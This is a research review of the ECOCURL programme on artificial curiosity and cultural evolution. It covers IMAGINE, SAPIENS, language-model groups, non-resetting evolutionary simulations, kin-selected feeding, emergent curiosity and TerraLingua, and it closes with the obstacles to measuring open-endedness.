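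The agent is a hand in a two-dimensional world with three objects in each scene, drawn from 32 types of animals, plants, furniture and other things. It can move, grasp objects, and make living things grow by bringing them supplies. A programmed partner ensures that the scene contains the objects needed for the agent's chosen goal. Afterwards, the partner uses short sentences to describe what the agent has done, but never gives orders or rewards. The agent learns from these descriptions to judge whether a sentence is true of a scene, and uses this judgement as its reward.

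The agent invents new goals by swapping words. If it has heard "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", which differ by one word, it treats "grasp" and "grow" as interchangeable. It has also heard "grasp green tree", so it can form "grow green tree", a goal its partner has never mentioned.

At first the agent is bad at growing plants. Animals grow when given either food or water, and the agent brings plants both equally often, although only water works for them. It has already learned to judge its attempts well enough to reward only those with water, so with practice it brings water more often. It corrects this mistake without being told that plants can grow.

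Colas and colleagues withheld some descriptions throughout training and then tested the agent on them. It achieved 76% of these goals on average with imagination and 51% without, compared with about 95% of the goals that the partner had described. Training on random strings of words did not significantly improve performance, so the content of the imagined goals matters. Only 45% of the goals produced by swapping were achievable, because the agent also imagined goals like growing a lamp. It also tried to feed the furniture, which the researchers compare to a child feeding a doll.

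The benefit also depended on how the agent processed a scene. The successful version applied the same small network to each object separately, which makes it easy to transfer a skill from one object to another. Imagination didn't help a version that processed the whole scene at once, which scored only 15% with it and 17% without.

The agent needed little help from its partner. When the partner was present in a random 10% of episodes, an agent with imagination did about as well on the withheld goals as an agent without imagination that had a partner in every episode. The agent with imagination did better when all the help came in the first 10% of episodes.

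The partner's grammar has only three verbs and 256 achievable goals. Swapping words never makes a sentence longer, so an agent with a fixed vocabulary has a finite number of goals and doesn't meet Sigaud and colleagues' definition of open-ended learning. Colas and colleagues avoided pretrained language models because they wanted to study development. A current language model can suggest "grow green tree" with no training in this world, so the swapping rule is now mainly of historical interest, though the way the agent learns to judge its own success remains more relevant.

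### Sharing discoveries in a group

IMAGINE has one learner, and its inventions go no further. Nisioti, Mahaut and colleagues (2022), in *Social Network Structure Shapes Innovation*, studied how discoveries spread, using a system called SAPIENS. Ten learners each play their own copy of a game in which they combine two elements to make a new one, as earth and water make mud. Each learner stores its past experiences and trains on them, and from time to time sends a random sample to its neighbours in a network. The researchers designed three tasks:

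- **Single path:** each new element leads to the next, with a higher reward each time.
- **Merging paths:** two paths each lead to a fairly good result, but the best result requires stopping partway along both and combining what they have produced.
- **Best of ten:** one of ten paths is much better than the others, and a learner has to explore and reject the rest to find out which.

The networks ranged from fully connected groups to a ring in which each learner had two neighbours. A "small-world" network has mostly local links and a few long ones. In the "dynamic" network, learners were grouped in pairs and occasionally visited another pair.

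All the groups solved the single path, including those that shared nothing. The other tasks separated them. The table gives the share of runs in which at least one member found the best solution:

| Group | Merging paths | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic | 65% or 75% (the paper gives both) | 60% |
| No sharing | 40% | 0% |
| Small-world | 30% | 10% |
| Ring | 20% | 10% |
| Fully connected | 0% | 0% |

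Fully connected groups failed on merging paths because their learners became alike. Sharing gives each learner a more varied memory, but it also fills every memory with the same experiences. If one learner finds a decent result at the end of the first path, its experiences soon dominate the whole group's training, and no learner is left to explore the second path. Nisioti and colleagues found significantly fewer distinct experiences across the whole group when it was fully connected than when it used the ring, the dynamic network or no sharing. Making the group larger did not help. In a separate game with a tempting small prize, a fully connected group of 20 found the larger prize early but still settled for the smaller one.

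This explanation does not apply to the best-of-ten task, where the groups without sharing had the least collective diversity and the fully connected ones did not come last. With so many paths to try, sharing information quickly increases the variety of what a group has seen. The group also needs some members to follow up the best path, and Nisioti and colleagues suggest that loosely connected networks make this easier.

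The advantage of the dynamic network is also less general than the table suggests. On merging paths, its lead over groups that shared nothing was not statistically significant, and the researchers had tuned the visits for that task. Frequent short visits ruined performance there but worked best on best of ten, the other harder task. A second dynamic network, inspired by foragers who spread out by day and gather round the fire at night, was more consistent, doing best in both tasks with 100 episodes apart followed by 10 together. Results from experiments with people are also mixed. Partial connection worked better in some, but Nisioti and colleagues also list one in which full connection worked best even on complex problems.

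Two years later, *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models* (Nisioti, Risi and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with six copies of GPT-3.5 turbo, using the recipes of Little Alchemy 2, a commercial game with 720 items. The models started with air, earth, fire and water and had 200 turns. Each model's prompt included its neighbours' successful and failed combinations.

With this set-up, the dynamic and fully connected groups did equally well. The dynamic groups did better only when the researchers imposed perfect copying, so that any item one model made appeared at once in its neighbours' inventories. Without this, the models were slow to adopt each other's discoveries. This clarifies the earlier result, because a network can make its members alike only if they copy each other. Models that copy poorly stay somewhat independent, however they are connected.

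In the experiment, a single GPT-3.5 turbo did no better than random choice when it had no target, and Llama 2 made only six items on average. With a target, GPT-3.5 turbo solved 90% of the easiest tasks, but only 50% when the researchers replaced the items' names with random letters. Both models are several generations old, so these scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

Newer work is relaxing the crude assumptions that learners copy perfectly and share everything. *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation* (2026) represents the rules of sharing as small programs that respond to the state of the group. A learner can use a shared element only on its next turn, and it keeps only the elements it has made itself.

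### Whether the studies form one story

Most of the studies don't produce something the next could start from, so together they don't support a single account of how culture begins and grows. The babbling learner ends up able to copy sounds that mean nothing to it, whereas COSMO's agents start with things to communicate about. COSMO's populations end up with vowels, consonants and syllables, but IMAGINE needs sentences with interchangeable words.

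The gap before IMAGINE is the widest. Colas and colleagues wrote the grammar and programmed the partner that speaks it, so their agent receives its language ready-made. The study is good evidence that language helps a curious learner find new goals, but it doesn't show that such learners would invent a language. SAPIENS doesn't use language. Its learners transfer memories directly to one another, which people cannot do, and pursue rewards that the researchers fixed. *The Ecology of Open-Ended Skill Acquisition* places SAPIENS under cultural evolution, although it has no successive generations of learners.

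These experiments also lack the pressure to cooperate and compete, which the framework treats as a main cause of culture. The adults who talk to the babbling learner don't respond to it, IMAGINE's partner always helps, and the SAPIENS learners can't take anything from each other because each has its own copy of the game.

The studies agree better on a narrower point: the value of other people's knowledge depends on when the learner receives it. The babbling learner gains nothing from adults until it can control its voice, IMAGINE gains most from a partner who is there at the beginning, and the SAPIENS groups do best when their members work apart before they share. The learners use quite different algorithms, so this pattern is unlikely to be specific to one of them. But it doesn't explain how learners would create a culture in the first place. For that, a population would have to invent a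 language because its members need it for their own goals, which is the central problem of ECOCURL.

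## The research programme and how far it has got

In the defence abstract of *The Ecology of Open-Ended Skill Acquisition*, Moulin-Frier described a programme to understand, model and simulate how open-ended skill acquisition emerges in artificial systems. A language that agents invent for themselves would be a small part of this programme. He also proposed a "humanist perspective" on AI, which treats it as a family of computational tools for understanding our species.

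The abstract does not describe a particular simulation. That comes from the 2026 report on ECOCURL, where Moulin-Frier sets the long-term aim of a large simulation in which cultural evolution arises from biological evolution. The route would lead through several "major transitions", a term from the biologist John Maynard Smith for steps such as the one from single cells to multicellular organisms. The report lists four ingredients:

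1. An environment with complex dynamics of its own, inspired by research on ancient climates and by human behavioural ecology. Things in it should also combine into new things, as a stone and a stick make an axe.
2. Artificial evolution that can produce varied bodies and nervous systems, possibly including those of autotelic agents.
3. Influence in both directions between populations and their niches.
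4. Influence of each generation on later ones, through the changes it leaves in the environment and through direct contact. Cultural transmission would start here.

Language and cooperation are not on the list, presumably because the simulation is supposed to produce them.

### A world that never resets

Reinforcement learning usually resets the environment after every episode, which erases whatever the agents did to it. This makes the third and fourth ingredients impossible, so Hamon and colleagues did not reset the environment in their 2023 study of evolving neural networks.

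The simulated world is a grid of 400 by 200 cells. Food spreads from cell to neighbouring cell, faster in the south than in the north, and very rarely appears on its own. If agents eat everything in an area, little grows back. Up to 1,000 agents live there, each with a small neural network (2,445 parameters) that includes a memory. The program does not score or reward them. An agent loses energy at every step and gains it by eating. If it keeps its energy above a threshold for 140 steps, it produces an offspring on the same cell, with a slightly mutated copy of its network. It dies after 200 steps with its energy exhausted, or at 650 steps old.

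The researchers started five runs of a million steps. Three collapsed, and they analysed one of the other two in detail. In that run, food was plentiful at first and most agents kept moving. The population grew and ate most of the food. After about 200,000 steps, it also became common for agents to stay beside a patch of food and eat sparingly while it spread. Both kinds of agent then coexisted for the rest of the run. In the other surviving run, the agents destroyed nearly all the patches, so most of them kept moving and lived on scattered food.

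Hamon and colleagues also took 50 agents from the end of the detailed run and put each one alone in small test worlds. Nine ate more greedily when food was scarce than when it was plentiful. At their 5% significance level, chance alone would produce two or three such differences, so most of the nine are probably real. When they allowed reproduction in the test world, agents ate more as newcomers appeared and then slowed down again.

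The researchers describe this as adaptation within a lifetime, but it could also be an inborn rule, such as eating less when a lot of food is in view. They left it to later work to find out how much the memory contributes.

The study does contain the third ingredient on a small scale, because what earlier agents ate determined where food remained, and this affected which way of life worked. It also contains a weak form of the fourth, because an agent that doesn't use up the food in its patch leaves some for its offspring, which are born there.

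Hamon's doctoral thesis, *Towards open-ended dynamics in Artificial Life and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which Moulin-Frier supervised, describes a more deliberate kind of niche construction. In preliminary experiments, groups of reinforcement-learning agents learned to farm by spreading the seeds of a useful plant, watering it and removing a competing one. They sometimes divided the labour, with some watering and others planting.

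### Parents that feed their young

Hamon and colleagues had wondered whether restraint at the food patch was a way of favouring one's own offspring. Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues studied a more direct form of such help in *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (2024). They presented the work at the EvoStar conference in 2025.

According to the theory of kin selection, a costly kindness can spread if it helps relatives, who are likely to carry the same inherited tendency. Hamilton's rule gives the condition:

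*rb* > *c*

where *r* is the relatedness of giver and receiver, *b* the benefit to the receiver and *c* the cost to the giver. A human parent and child have an *r* of one half, so the benefit must be more than twice the cost. In the simulation a child is a near-copy of its single parent and *r* is close to 1. Feeding a child should therefore spread whenever the child gains more than the parent loses.

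The grid measures 100 by 100 cells and holds up to 2,500 agents. A plant supplies 20 units of energy. Newborns start with 65 units, and an agent needs 85 to reproduce, which uses 30. An agent can also give 20 units to the agent it is facing. Agents can see which others are infants (younger than 100 steps) and which are their own offspring. An agent that feeds another only loses energy, and the program does not reward it for feeding.

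The researchers made infancy harder in three ways: they reduced the energy infants got from food, made their attempts to eat fail more often, or made their attempts to move fail more often. They ran 20 simulations of 500,000 steps for each setting. Where feeding did more to lengthen infants' lives, agents fed others more and favoured their own offspring more strongly. Across all the runs, the estimated benefit of feeding to infants' lifespan accounted for 25% of the variation in the amount of feeding and 12% of the variation in its selectivity (both on a logarithmic scale). The measure of selectivity adjusts for parents often facing their own offspring anyway. Amount and selectivity were much more closely related, with one accounting for 71% of the variation in the other.

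Taylor-Davies and colleagues estimated the benefit by comparing the lifespans of infants that did and did not receive food from others. This probably overstates the benefit, because infants that die immediately have no chance to be fed, and such deaths are most common in the harshest settings. The close link between the amount of feeding and its selectivity doesn't depend on this estimate and is the better evidence for kin selection.

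In one further experiment, the researchers removed the signal that identifies an agent's own offspring, and in another they scattered newborns at random across the grid. Both changes weakened the pattern, but scattering weakened it considerably more. When newborns stay near their parents, a parent that feeds whichever infant is next to it will usually feed its own.

This is a success for the programme, since generosity evolved without the researchers setting it as a goal. But they had built in the action of feeding, and parents pass on only energy and a mutated copy of their network. These agents have no memory and never learn, so they have no knowledge to hand down. Taylor-Davies and colleagues suggest that a changing environment might lead parents to teach or demonstrate. Feeding one's own young is also common among animals, whereas the theories of human cooperation in the ORIGINS framework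 are mainly about why people help those who are not close relatives. This study doesn't address that question.

### Curiosity without a reward for it

Testing Moulin-Frier's hypothesis that curiosity evolved as a way to adapt quickly calls for a simulation in which agents become curious without being rewarded for exploring. Hamon reports a preliminary sign of such curiosity in section 4.4 of his 2025 thesis.

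In the experiment, an agent moves coloured objects around a grid and tries to combine them. Some pairs make a new object, and one of these recipes earns a reward. Each episode has several trials. The recipes stay the same throughout and the agent remembers earlier trials, but the reward switches to a different recipe partway through. Hamon trained the agent by meta-reinforcement learning, with new recipes and colours in every episode.

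Once the agent has made the rewarded object, it collects the reward until the trial ends, whatever else it does. It can therefore spend the remaining time trying other combinations, which brings no extra reward during that time but helps after the switch. When the objects could have infinitely many colours, the agent wasted its spare time and had to search again after the switch. When the number of colours was finite, it used its spare time in the second trial to try other combinations, and went straight to the right recipe after the switch.

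The evidence is thin, because Hamon shows only one test episode for each version and does not report how often the behaviour occurs. The agent also lost nothing by exploring, whereas an animal that explores after a meal uses energy and may meet a predator. The behaviour came from training on a reward that a designer had chosen. Hamon proposes trying to evolve it instead, with a measure of fitness that includes satiety, since a full animal gains nothing by eating more.

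Hamon concludes that the results again show the importance of a variable environment. The two versions don't test this, though, because the reward switched in both. If anything, the version with unlimited colours was more varied, and curiosity did not appear in it. A version without the switch would be a better test.

### Why curious agents need to agree

In *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments*, Nisioti, Masquil and colleagues (2022) studied pairs of agents that shared a world and could choose their own goals from the start. Agents that chose their goals independently failed at tasks that needed cooperation. The ECOCURL proposal had instead predicted that curiosity would largely solve a familiar problem of group learning, which is that each agent's surroundings keep changing as the others learn.

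Suppose a door has two locks and each of two agents can carry only one key. If each agent picks one of six goals at random, they pick the same goal in only a sixth of the episodes. In the other episodes, an agent whose goal is to open the door gets no help and learns little from the attempt. With a hundred goals, they would pick the same one in only a hundredth of the episodes.

The agents in the study had navigation tasks and a fixed list of goals, some of which needed both of them. Nisioti and colleagues first controlled how often the two pursued the same joint goal during training, and found that this was highly correlated with performance. They then let the agents coordinate by themselves, in the following way:

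1. At random, one agent becomes the leader and the other the follower.
2. The leader picks a goal and sends a message.
3. The follower picks its own goal on the basis of the message.
4. Both agents act, and each uses its own reward to update a table that links goals with messages.

At first the two agents' messages meant nothing. When the agents happened to have the same goal, they tended to get more reward, which strengthened the links between messages and goals that they had just used. They eventually performed as well as a pair whose goals a central controller had matched.

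In this study, shared goals were sufficient for the agents to master the joint tasks, and messages were one way to share goals. ECOCURL draws the broader conclusion that agents that choose their own goals need communication to cooperate, but an agent might also manage by watching what the other is doing and joining in. The researchers supplied the message channel, the two roles and the list of goals, and each message stands for a whole goal, so the code has no grammar. Even so, the study goes some way towards the missing step in the account of culture, because its agents develop a code that they need for goals they picked themselves. ECOCURL acknowledges that larger groups and richer goals remain an open problem.

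### Populations of language models

Language models avoid that problem because they already have a rich language, so researchers can study how information spreads in a population without waiting for a language to emerge. ECOCURL describes one such experiment, which Jérémy Perez and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. It used transmission chains, in which each model receives the previous model's text and produces a new one from it. The texts drifted towards particular levels of toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length, which the researchers call cultural attractors.

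These experiments help explain what happens to information as it passes through many models, and ECOCURL proposes extending them to groups that include people. The experiments can't explain where culture came from, because the models learned their language from training data. To address this, ECOCURL suggests either placing language models in simulated environments where they have to sense and act, or using them only to analyse the codes that simpler agents invent.

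Outside the programme, *TerraLingua* (2026), a study from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, comes close to the first suggestion. Its language-model agents live on a grid, where they must gather energy to survive. They have limited lifespans and can talk, reproduce and write texts. The texts stay on the grid after the agents that wrote them die, and other agents can modify or build on them. The models don't change, so anything that accumulates must accumulate in the texts. A separate system, the "AI Anthropologist", uses language models to analyse the records without influencing the agents.

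The researchers report cooperative norms, division of labour, attempts at governance, and families of texts that branched as agents built on earlier ones. Outcomes differed between runs, and the researchers traced the differences to particular innovations and forms of organisation.

This is outside support for the fourth ingredient, since lasting traces allowed later agents to extend the work of earlier ones. It is much weaker evidence that scarcity and death give rise to institutions. The models' training data already included descriptions of norms, specialists and governments, which the models may have reproduced. An observer built from language models may also readily identify human institutions in what other language models write.

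### What stands in the way

In the project report, Moulin-Frier acknowledges obstacles, including the lack of a general measure of open-endedness. Researchers in the studies of evolution and culture therefore designed measures to fit what they had observed in each study. This is reasonable for a first look at something unexpected, but it makes the studies hard to compare and lets researchers choose measures that make their results look better.

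Hamon explains why a general measure of open-endedness is hard to find. A well-known test by Bedau and colleagues uses statistics of evolutionary activity, but some simulations have passed it at the highest level while falling far short of natural evolution. Counting novelties doesn't work either, because a screen of random noise almost never shows the same image twice, yet no human observer would call it open-ended. One remedy is to count something as new only if a statistical model of everything so far could not have predicted it. But an open-ended system should eventually outgrow any model an observer has of it.

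It is easier to tell when a system has stopped producing anything new. Hamon reports that diversity levelled off in all the very long runs of *Flow-Lenia*, the cellular automaton in which patterns with different rules compete for matter. Hamon suspects that the system lacks some condition necessary for continued novelty, though a larger grid or longer runs might change the result.

The second obstacle is the amount of computation needed. Simulating a million steps in the world without resets took only about 20 minutes on one graphics processor, but those agents had tiny networks and did no reinforcement learning. Combining long simulations with learning or large networks, as the planned simulation would have to, takes far more computation. Researchers also don't know beforehand which environments will produce anything interesting. Even at 20 minutes each, trying 1,000 of them one after another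 would take two weeks. The project had planned a three-dimensional demonstration in the style of Minecraft, but replaced it with Vivarium, a two-dimensional platform for thousands of agents, because its questions had come to depend more on population size than on realistic space.

The third obstacle is that no single simulation joins the parts. The main studies differ in where new behaviour comes from and in what agents leave behind:

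| Study | Source of behaviour | Lasting effect on the environment | What agents pass to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamon and colleagues | Evolution | Depleted or spared food patches | Networks, food patches |
| Taylor-Davies and colleagues | Evolution | Eaten plants | Networks, energy |
| Hamon, curiosity experiment | Reinforcement learning | None | Nothing (one agent) |
| Nisioti and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | None | Messages about goals |
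| *TerraLingua* | Pretraining, shared texts | Texts that outlive their authors | Texts, energy |

Combining them takes more than programming. For instance, an agent in the world without resets lives for at most 650 steps, and reinforcement learning usually needs far more experience than that. Moulin-Frier's team has also made little progress on the second ingredient, since it has mostly evolved networks inside fixed, identical bodies. In the Lenia studies, bodies do form by themselves, but they don't learn.

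### What a simulation can show about human history

The humanist perspective is less demanding than the engineering aim, since we can learn from a simulated world even if it isn't open-ended. Moulin-Frier applied this perspective to AI in general in 2022. The 2026 report links it to the planned simulation, which would be used to study how human ecology, evolution and culture interact.

A simulation can show that a mechanism can produce an outcome, and which parts of the mechanism are necessary under the model's assumptions. Taylor-Davies and colleagues could easily simulate evolution with offspring scattered at random, an experiment nobody can run on human evolution. Their results also suggest that kin selection doesn't require discrete genes, because their agents inherit only a set of continuous network weights.

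A simulation can't show by itself that things actually happened that way, because several mechanisms may lead to the same outcome. The same mechanism may also lead to different outcomes. The two surviving runs of Hamon and colleagues followed identical rules, yet one kept its food patches and the other destroyed nearly all of them. Since human history happened only once, a correct model might fail to reproduce it, and a wrong model might reproduce it by luck. To choose between models, researchers would have to build in real climate records and then check the results against fossils and artefacts that they hadn't used to set the models up. None of the simulations above does this.

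In 2024 the team signed a contract with a company called Pontos to apply its ecological simulations to sustainable fishing. This may provide a more practical test, because researchers can compare a prediction with the next season's catch.
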